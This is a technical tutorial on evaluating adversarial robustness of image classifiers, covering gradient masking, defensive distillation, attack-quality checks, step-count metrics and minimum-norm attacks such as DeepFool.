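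Suppose an attack with a reach of 20 levels makes the classifier err on eight of ten images, at distances of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 levels. With a longer reach, the attack would also succeed on the other two, at 30 and 45 levels.

| Treatment of the two failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Record 0 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Record 20, the reach | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Raise the cap until they flip | 11.8 | 5.5 |

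Leaving out the images on which the attack fails cuts the mean by more than half. The median can still be computed if fewer than half of the images fail and the attacker ranks the failures above all the measured sizes. Even if some of the failed images have an error nearby, this median is an upper bound on the median minimum distortion, because overstating an image's distance can never lower the median.

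Leaving failures out can even reverse a comparison. Suppose classifier A's four test images flip at 4, 4, 18 and 18 levels, and classifier B's flip at 4, 4, 30 and 30. B does at least as well on every image. But if the attack has a reach of 20 levels and its failures are left out, the mean is 11 for A and 4 for B.

Attacks on defended models can fail on many images. The more robust of Durgule's two models classified 84.43% of the test images correctly without an attack and 75.26% under PGD with a budget of 0.1, so the attack failed on about 89% of the images the model had classified correctly. With that many failures, the median distance is unknown too.

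Durgule's attack was projected, so more steps would not have taken it past the budget. In an unprojected attack, the attacker can raise T until the classifier errs on nearly every image. Carlini and colleagues expect an unbounded attack to succeed on every image eventually, and they treat anything less as a sign of a faulty attack. They recommend reporting the mean or median distance, or stating a threshold and counting every larger distance as a failure. If the attack still fails on some images after T is raised, the number of failures should be reported with the median.

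In L∞, a plain mid-grey image can also give a crude upper bound on the missing distances. No pixel is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so if the classifier gives the grey image a label other than y, the minimum distortion is at most 0.5, or 127.5 levels. Using this value for the two failures in the example gives a mean of 29.8, which is a valid upper bound but far above 11.8.

### A convergence test

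Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps does not raise it. For an unprojected attack, this tests only whether the cap on steps, T, is high enough. An image that flips on step nine has the same measured perturbation size whether T is 100 or 200. Testing the measured sizes requires changing the step size α as well. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps an attack needs is generally inversely proportional to the step size, so the natural test is to halve α, double T to keep the same reach, and repeat until the measured sizes stop changing.

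The table applies this test to the curved classifier, with normalised steps from (0, 0.01).

| Step size | Step cap | Steps taken | Distance at first error | After bisecting the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.764 | 0.729 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7 | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 14 | 0.651 | 0.621 |
| 0.025 | 80 | 26 | 0.606 | 0.602 |

Between the second and third rows, the distance at the first error falls by only 0.009, but the distance after bisection falls by 0.038. The two differ because the step of 0.1 happened to end almost exactly on the boundary, while the step of 0.05 overshot it. Bisection removes the effect of where the last step lands. Without it, someone might stop reducing the step size too early, so distances should be bisected before step sizes are compared.

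The bisected distances fall by 0.070, 0.038 and 0.019, roughly halving the reduction each time. If this continues, the remaining reductions will total about 0.019, which puts the limit near 0.583. The exact value for infinitely small steps is 0.584. Getting closer to the minimum distortion of 0.484 requires a different path, such as one from another starting point or towards a chosen class.

On a neural network, the test should compare perturbation sizes image by image, because increases and decreases can cancel in an average. It should also track the number of failures, since an attack with half the step size can get stuck on an image that a longer step would have flipped. For each image, the attacker can keep the shortest distance found at any step size. Four runs with successively halved steps take about 15 times as many steps as the first run alone. The test can therefore be run on a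 sample of images, and the remaining images attacked with the longest step that gave nearly the same sizes as the shorter ones.

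## When gradients mislead the attack

Even with a sensible step size and a high step cap, an unprojected attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest error, because every step relies on the gradient to point towards an error. Some classifiers exhibit gradient masking, where there are errors close to an image but the gradient there is zero, points elsewhere, or changes from one run to the next. The attack then finds either no error or one much farther away than the nearest, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

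### Saturated softmax

With two classes and a large logit gap G, the cross-entropy gradient is scaled by about e^−G, the probability of the wrong class. Attack code commonly uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so this factor rounds to zero once G exceeds about 104.

Part of the gradient disappears much earlier. Common implementations compute the term for the correct class as (p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y), which becomes zero at a gap of about 17 because p(y) rounds to exactly 1. Beyond that gap, the gradient still includes the term for raising the wrong class's score but not the one for lowering the correct class's score.

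Sign steps and normalised steps compensate for a very small gradient, but not for a zero gradient. Suppose we multiply both logits by 200 in the linear example with the gap 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1. Every image keeps its label, and the minimum distortion at (0.4, 0.2) is still 0.143 in L∞. But the gap there is now 200, the probability of the other class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the computed gradient is zero. The attack stays at (0.4, 0.2) however many steps it takes. With less extreme scaling the attack moves, though perhaps towards the wrong class, as in the earlier three-class example.

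### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this fault is defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and three colleagues proposed. It uses a softmax that divides the logits by a constant τ, called the temperature:

p(j) = exp(z(j)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(z(i)/τ)

The defence has four steps.

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Replace each training label with that network's probabilities. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
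3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Classify new images with the second network at a temperature of 1.

The second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large to make confident predictions despite the division by 100. The last step removes the division and keeps the large logits. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. On the distilled network, most wrong-class probabilities rounded to zero, and so did the gradients.

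In early tests on MNIST, the success rate of the developers' attack fell from 91% at a distillation temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation in the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They shrank the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. The minimum-norm attacks in their longer paper work on the logits directly and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distance to a randomly chosen wrong class.

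| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 distances rose by about 80%. This is still far short of a defence that stops 99.5% of attacks. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance (a correlation of −0.05), although the success rate of the older attack again fell rapidly as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature therefore made errors harder for that attack to find, but did not move them further from the original input.

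Dividing the logits by the temperature before the attack restores the gradients and makes the L-BFGS attack work again, but it does not fix the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Dividing the logits

Croce and Hein ran a similar experiment on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They attacked 1,000 images with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits cannot change any predicted label, but it made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

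Their comparison of step sizes used the same model. With the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 78.94% at all three step sizes, with and without momentum, and with Auto-PGD. When PGD maximised the negative of the smallest logit gap instead, robust accuracy was between 40% and 43%. An image that doesn't move gives the same result at every step size, so the agreement among the seven cross-entropy attacks doesn't show that they converged. The convergence test described earlier can't detect this fault unless the attacker also counts the failures.

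The logit gap avoids the softmax, but its gradient still grows and shrinks with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle mask it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is

−(z(y) − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. But on Atzmon and colleagues' model, PGD with this loss left robust accuracy between 45% and 57%, depending on the step size, making it a weaker attack than PGD with the plain logit gap. Trying several losses is therefore safer than relying on one.

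### Rounding and randomness inside the classifier

Some defences process the image before classifying it, such as by rounding the pixel values or compressing the image as a JPEG file. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at them. The gradient therefore gives no information about how larger changes to the pixels would affect the classifier's output.

The usual remedy for misleading gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real classifier to compute the scores, but computes the gradient with a smooth replacement for the component that causes the problem. If the component returns nearly the same image it receives, the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

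A component can also spoil the gradient even if it leaves its input mathematically unchanged. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, one of which passed its outputs through log(exp(v)). This returns v in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic exp(v) overflows when v is above 88 and rounds to zero when v is below about −104. The defence stopped working once they removed this step.

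Randomised classifiers add noise to the image or to their internal values, so the gradient at the same image differs from one run to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they attacked randomised models.

Stopping at the first error is also risky when the classifier is randomised. Tramèr and colleagues found one that mislabelled an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. With a 5% chance of error at each test, an attack has a 64% chance of stopping within 20 steps even if no step moves the image closer to the boundary. The measured size would then be too small to be a useful upper bound. To avoid this, the attacker can classify each image many times and count an error only if the majority label is wrong.

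Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random values before blaming randomness for a failed attack. If the attack still fails when the classifier always gives the same output for a given input, the attack itself is faulty. Once it succeeds, the attacker can gradually restore the randomness.

### Jagged losses

A gradient can be correct at a point and still misleading a short distance away. Suppose an image can move in one direction by a distance u, and the logit gap is

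1 − 5u + 0.05 · sin(400u).

The last term never changes the gap by more than 0.05, and the nearest error in this direction is at u ≈ 0.197. But the slope of the gap is −5 + 20 · cos(400u), which ranges from −25 to 15. At u = 0 the slope is 15, so the attack moves backwards. With very small steps, it gets stuck at u ≈ −0.003.

The attacker can almost cancel the ripple by averaging the slope over many random points around the image. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for these points, the average slope is about −5, which points the right way.

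The k-winners-take-all defence (k-WTA) deliberately produces such a surface. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values it keeps, and the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the logit gap for changes of up to 0.1% of the input and found plateaus separated by jumps.

The developers of k-WTA had reported 50.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for a classifier that combined their defence with adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on it for 400 steps, the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points at every step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps. This takes two million gradients per image, which is practical for an attacker who tests only a few images. Adversarial training alone leaves accuracy far above 0.16%, so adding k-WTA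 had made the classifier less robust.

### An attack with no limit should always succeed

Carlini and colleagues expect an unbounded attack to succeed on every image, since it could turn the image into a picture of something else. If the attack fails, it has missed errors that must exist.

A plain mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image in L∞, and the classifier gives it only one label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at most 10%, and the median minimum distortion is at most 0.5. These limits apply to any defence, so a higher figure is wrong. For MNIST in L2, Carlini and colleagues use other digits instead of grey. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so they reject any claim of robustness beyond that distance.

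This check needs no knowledge of the defence and can expose a problem in published results. One of the papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined reported attacks on MNIST that failed to reduce accuracy to zero with a budget of 0.5. Tramèr's team took this as a sign that the attacks were weak. A simple attack that tried a few thousand random perturbations then cut accuracy to below 50% with a budget of only 0.3.

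A failure shows that something is wrong with the attack, provided the step cap was high enough. Success shows much less. Suppose a classifier rounds one pixel to whole brightness levels and leaves another alone, and that its logit gap is

1 − 5 · round(u) − v,

where u and v are the changes to the two pixels. Both pixels start at black. The nearest error is about 0.2 away, mostly in the direction of u. But rounding makes the gradient for u zero, so the attack changes only v and reaches an error when the second pixel is white, at a distance of 1. It would succeed on every image of this kind and return five times the minimum distortion each time.

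### Six warning signs

Pintor and colleagues built the check into a set of six automatic warnings, each with a suggested remedy.

| Warning | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Replace the faulty component when computing gradients (BPDA) |
| Unstable loss | The loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 differs by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws (EOT) |
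| Discarded success | The run finds an error but ends on a correctly labelled image | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps |
| Failed transfer | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unlimited attack fails | An attack with no budget finds no error | Change the loss |

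An unprojected attack that stops at the first error cannot discard a success, but the other five warnings apply to it.

They tested the warnings on seven defences, using 100 images for each. They first repeated the original evaluation, then applied the remedies the warnings suggested. The last column shows how many images, out of ten, an unlimited version of the original attack failed on.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After the remedies | Unlimited attack failed |
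|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 10 |
| k-WTA | 67% | 9% | 4 |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | none reported |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 3 |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 1% | 8 |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | none reported |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 3% | 10 |

No warning appeared for two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained one. The attack on the detector failed for a trivial reason. Its developers had taken raw gradient steps, and the gradients were very small. Normalising the steps and increasing their number from 50 to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

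The unlimited attack revealed no problem in the evaluations of random transformations or JPEG compression, although both had greatly overstated robustness. Other warning signs did appear in those two cases. Pintor and colleagues stress that a defence may still be weak even if none of the six warning signs appears.

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six models from well-regarded papers, five of them available through RobustBench. The unbounded attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for at least one of the published accuracies. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein's full set of four attacks gave a robust accuracy of 59.53%, only about two points lower than with PGD alone. The unbounded attack may be getting stuck well outside the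 usual budget of 8/255, where a fixed-budget test never searches. An unprojected attack does search there, so the warning matters more when measuring distances.

### Planting a known error

These warnings depend on recognising the symptoms of a bad attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct test. They alter the classifier so that, for every image, some change within the budget causes an error, then check whether the attack finds one.

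For each test image, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pick random points well inside the ball of radius ε around the image, and other random points exactly ε away.
2. Pass all of them through the classifier up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it to separate the inner points from the outer ones. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
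4. Run the original attack on the altered classifier, starting from the original image.

The outer points now count as errors, so at least one error lies within ε. Everything before the last layer is unchanged, including any component that masks gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues also match the range of the new logits to that of the old ones, because very large logits could make the attack fail. The attack's score is the share of images on which it finds an error within ε, and it needs 0.95 to pass.

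They applied the test to thirteen published defences. The original attacks failed it on eleven, nine of which other researchers had already broken. The other two defences turned out to be weak as well:

- The attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. The code had let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack, so the classifier behaved differently from the one under test. With these averages frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
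- The attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues had ignored the detector and targeted only the classifier. A new attack on both scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because the altered classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attack's score with that of a random attack that tries about as many images. If the two scores are close, a high score is little evidence that the attack is strong.

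The test is particularly useful for an unprojected attack because it also checks the distance. The planted error guarantees that the minimum distortion is at most ε, so an attack that succeeds only at 3ε has overstated the distance at least threefold, even though it would pass the 100% check. A good score applies only to the altered classifier, and the original may have errors that are harder to find.

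### Comparing with other attacks

A check that takes less compute is to run an attack that doesn't use gradients on the same images. Gradients give an attacker more information, so a gradient attack should normally do better. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models at budgets of about 8/255. The two PGD columns use steps of ε/4. The random search is Square Attack, which uses the model's scores but no gradients.

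| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit gap | Random search | Four attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.83% | 45.82% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.28% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 85.73% | 0.54% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues (k-WTA) | 79.28% | 36.03% | 35.53% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

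On Mądry and colleagues' model, random search is the weakest attack, as is normal. On the next two models, random search does far better than PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and changing the loss solves the problem. On k-WTA, changing the loss barely helps, because the jumps inside the network affect both losses. The comparison therefore also gives some idea of whether the problem comes from the loss or the network.

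Random search can also fail. If the softmax has saturated, the probabilities are as flat as the loss, so the search must use the logits or only the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues add that most current gradient-free attacks fail against randomised models.

An attacker can also use a transfer attack, finding inputs that fool an undefended network and trying them on the defended one. This requires no gradients from the defence. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation a second time this way, using altered images that the undefended network misclassified with high confidence. In a test with two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all such images fooled the second network once the first network's logit for the wrong class was about 20 higher than for any other class. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed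 transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

The simplest comparison uses random noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest sampling points far from the original and, after every error, restricting the search to smaller distances. They recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images. Random noise is bad at finding nearby errors when an image has thousands of pixel values, so it should almost never beat a working gradient attack. As with repeated runs, the attacker should compare distances image by image. If a cruder method finds a closer error for an image, that image is a good place to start looking for the fault.

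## Counting steps to misclassification instead of measuring distance

Some researchers count the steps an attack takes before the classifier errs, instead of measuring how far the image has moved. This count, called steps to failure, takes no extra work to collect, but it measures effort in units of the step size, which is easy to overlook.

An unprojected attack that takes k steps of size α from the original image ends at most kα away, in the norm of the steps. With sign steps, the L∞ distance equals kα if at least one pixel value moved the same way every time, which is likely among thousands of pixels. The L2 distance can more easily fall below kα. Suppose an attack takes L2-normalised steps of 0.1 on two images. The first image moves in a straight line and is misclassified after six steps, at a distance of 0.6. The second moves four steps in one direction and then four at right angles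 to it, and is misclassified after eight steps, at a distance of about 0.57.

| Image | Steps | Steps × α | L2 distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, straight path | 6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Second, bent path | 8 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

The second image took more steps but ended closer to its original. If someone attacks the first image with steps of 0.05 instead, its count doubles to 12, although neither the image nor the classifier has changed. Step counts therefore can't be compared across different step sizes.

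Step counts are also coarse, because successful attacks often take fewer than ten steps and many images tie. Doldo and colleagues note that a few images need thousands of steps, so the average count depends heavily on the step cap. If an image is still not misclassified at the cap, its count is censored, like the missing distances discussed earlier. For some of these images, the projected attack has begun to cycle and would never succeed.

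### Stopping early during training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version, usually the one with the highest loss that PGD can find within the budget. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2020) argues that such images can be too hard to learn from. A strong attack can push an image deep into the region of another class, where the network must also fit ordinary images of that class.

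Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), stops PGD τ steps after the first misclassification. With τ = 0, it stops at the first misclassification, as an unprojected attack does, but it keeps the projection. When τ equals the maximum number of steps, FAT becomes standard adversarial training. Images that are never misclassified still go through all the steps.

In their experiments, raising τ kept lowering accuracy on unaltered images, while robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, reached 89.34% accuracy on unaltered images when trained with FAT, compared with 87.30% with standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was about the same, at 46.13% with FAT and 45.80% with standard adversarial training.

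FAT also saves computation, because most attacks stop early at the start of training. The average number of gradient computations per image rose during training, with a slight jump each time the learning rate dropped. Zhang, Xu and colleagues interpret this as growing robustness, which is reasonable because the architecture, attack settings and training images stay the same between epochs. But the count could also rise this way if the network were learning to mask its gradients.

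### Weighting images by their step count

FAT uses the first error only as a signal to stop. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) treat the number of steps to that error as a distance in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by its step count κ, or "precisely by κ × α".

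The code runs PGD for K steps and adds one to κ before each step if the current image still has the correct label. An image that the classifier already gets wrong normally has κ = 0, and one that flips on the first step has κ = 1. An image that flips only on the last step gets κ = K, and so does one that never flips. The weight on an image's loss is

w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))] / 2,

which the method then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. The constant λ shifts the point at which the weight falls. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, which is standard adversarial training. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weights before division are as follows.

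| κ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

An image that flips after three steps thus counts more than 20,000 times as much as one that survives.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. An image that starts at the original and moves in a straight line reaches the edge of the ball in four steps. At κ = 7, κ × α is 14/255, although projection has kept the image within 8/255. Beyond four steps, the count reflects how long PGD searched inside the ball and no longer approximates a distance. With λ = 0, the weight drops from 0.88 to almost nothing over this same range.

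GAIRAT's reported gains over standard adversarial training were large. On a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint of each training run, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 53.76% with GAIRAT and 46.73% with standard adversarial training. Against a longer PGD attack with five random starts, the gain at the best checkpoint was 4.33 points.

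### The re-evaluation of GAIRAT

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's logits by a positive constant before running PGD. For a GAIRAT model trained only on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. They attribute the weakness to the reweighting, which rescales the loss and biases the model towards certain images.

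A possible reason, seen in the earlier three-class example, is that larger logits concentrate the gradient's pull on the runner-up.

Tests with other attacks support the same conclusion. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained Wide ResNets with all three methods and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | FAT | GAIRAT |
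|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.80% | 89.70% | 86.30% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.43% | 48.79% | 58.74% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 49.12% | 48.72% | 55.64% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.38% | 52.39% | 45.57% |
| AutoAttack | 48.46% | 47.48% | 40.30% |

FAT's tradeoff holds up fairly well, with about two points of clean accuracy gained for one point of robust accuracy lost. GAIRAT leads by a wide margin against the two attacks that maximize cross-entropy loss but trails by about eight points against the others.

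*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports the same split within AutoAttack. It found that GAIRAT was much less robust to the other three attacks than to Auto-PGD, and concluded that GAIRAT masks gradients. But two of those three attacks also follow gradients, so the main cause is probably the cross-entropy loss. An unprojected attack using that loss could therefore inflate both the distances and the step counts measured on a GAIRAT model.

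The step count itself contributed to the failure. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. They also found that, of the 50,000 training images, the 10,000 most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. GAIRAT may therefore almost ignore an image that resists PGD but is vulnerable to another attack.

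Wang and colleagues show how this can happen on a single image. PGD stopped making progress after about 14 steps and had still not caused an error after 50, so the image looked very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and a line search for the step size followed a similar path at first, but it kept making progress and caused an error at about the fifteenth step.

An alternative to the count is a probability margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. On a smaller network, switching to this margin raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.32% to about 44%, but raised accuracy under PGD by only about one point. The weighting formula changed too, so the margin may not explain the whole gain. The result was still no better than the 44.90% from standard adversarial training, which uses no weights. The reweighting did help when combined with TRADES,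 another training method, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.10% to 50.60%.

Three of GAIRAT's developers also co-wrote that paper, so it is the closest thing to a detailed reply. The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks" and argues that no defence trained against one attack can be expected to stop them all. This is a fair point about defences in general, but GAIRAT did worse against the other attacks than training without weights.

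In their code repository, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack for a version of GAIRAT trained with 500,000 additional images. The same table lists 59.53%, at a very slightly larger budget, for the model by Carmon and colleagues, who supplied those images and did not use GAIRAT's weights. The extra data therefore seem to explain the high figure, and the reweighting added almost nothing. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still includes GAIRAT as a baseline, with 17.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and 58.43% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

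### Ranking images within one model

A step count is more useful when only the ranking of the images matters. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to detect adversarial examples. An attack designed to make a small change leaves the image just past the decision boundary, so a second attack needs few steps to flip the label again. Ordinary images usually lie farther from the boundary and take more steps.

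They first checked this idea with CLEVER, which uses sampling to estimate a lower bound on the minimum distortion. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average score was 0.385 before an attack and 0.033 after repeated sign steps. After the fast gradient sign method it was 0.274, perhaps because a single long step often lands well past the boundary. Detection should therefore be harder for images that an attacker has pushed farther, though the change to those images is also more visible.

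Zhao and colleagues found that CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on their graphics card, far too long for a detector, so they looked at the effort needed to attack an image instead. In a test on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks took longer on images with higher CLEVER scores. They counted steps because running time also varies with the load on the machine. Since the detector applies the same attacks with the same settings to one model, the step size cancels out of the ranking. The ranking can still put some images in the wrong order because attacks may follow bent paths.

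### Comparing models

Comparing step counts between models requires more assumptions. Durgule trained three small networks with the same architecture on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. One network had standard training, and the other two had adversarial training with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
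|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded 20 steps of projected PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and asked which features of the paths revealed the difference in robustness. The main analysis used a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.025. The mean loss after the last step was nearly the same for the two defended models, at 0.388 and 0.440. The model with the steadier gradients was the less robust one, so gradient alignment did not indicate greater robustness either.

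Steps to failure distinguished the models more clearly. The ordinary model mostly failed immediately after the first step (step 0 in Durgule's numbering, κ = 1 in GAIRAT's). The model trained at 0.1 had failures scattered over the run, and the model trained at 0.2 had a large spike at the final step, with many images surviving the whole attack. Durgule concludes that the timing of failures reflects robustness more directly than the loss or the gradients do.

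The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 60-point gap between the defended models appears at a budget of 0.2, while the paths come from attacks at 0.1, where the two differ by only 2.3 points. One would expect similar losses at that budget. Of the images that each model originally classified correctly, about 85% and 89% were still classified correctly after PGD at 0.1, even when Durgule kept the worst of three random starts. Most images in both groups should therefore have reached the step cap, so the counts can distinguish the models mainly through the minority that were misclassified. The counts do separate the ordinary model from the defended ones, but so does the loss, which rose much faster on the ordinary model.

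Step counts also don't reflect distance in this setup. Each run began at a random point up to 0.1 from the original in every pixel. With 784 pixels, at least one will almost certainly reach the limit of 0.1 on the first step, so an image that fails at step 0 and one that fails at step 15 have almost the same L∞ distance. Durgule also tested only one small architecture on one dataset, so the pattern may not hold for larger networks.

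An unprojected attack from the original image would restore the link between step count and distance, but comparing two models would still require the same norm, step size, loss and step cap for both. Even then, the scale of the logits would affect the count. In the three-class example, multiplying the logits by 10 left every label unchanged but increased the distance to the first error from 0.204 to 0.5. With steps of 0.01, the count would rise from about 21 to 50.

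A step count can support a rough ranking of images within one model under the same attack settings, but it is weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. Stopping the attack at the first error also provides the altered image, and computing its distance from the original takes very little extra computation.

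## Attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation

An unprojected attack can overestimate the minimum distortion even when the gradients are reliable. It may move toward the wrong class, overshoot the decision boundary or cross it far from the nearest point, and it stops as soon as the label changes. Minimum-norm attacks try to avoid these errors. They also return misclassified images, so their distances are still upper bounds on the minimum distortion, but the bounds are usually tighter.

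### DeepFool and the nearest class

The cross-entropy gradient favours the most probable wrong classes, which may not be the nearest. *DeepFool* chooses the class by estimated distance instead. Write G(j) = z(y) − z(j) for the logit gap to class j. If the gap were linear, the L2 distance to the boundary with class j would be

d(j) = G(j) / ‖∇G(j)‖₂

The attack computes d(j) for every wrong class, picks the class with the smallest value, and moves the image to the estimated boundary with that class:

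step = −G(j) · ∇G(j) / ‖∇G(j)‖₂²

This step has length d(j), so the user doesn't choose a step size. If the label has not changed, the attack repeats the calculation from the new image. Because the final image can lie exactly on the boundary, the attack then multiplies the whole change by 1.02.

In the earlier three-class example, the gaps are 1 − 5u for class A and 0.5 − v for class B. The estimates are d(A) = 1/5 = 0.2 and d(B) = 0.5/1 = 0.5, so DeepFool moves toward A and reaches the boundary at u = 0.2 in one step. Stretching the perturbation at the end brings it to 0.204. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies the gaps and gradients by 10, so the estimates and the result stay the same. With those scaled logits, the unprojected cross-entropy attack went to B and ended at 0.5.

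For L∞, DeepFool divides the gap by the L1 norm of its gradient and takes a sign step of that length. On the two-pixel linear classifier with the gap 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1, the step from (0.4, 0.2) has length 1/7, which is the exact minimum distortion.

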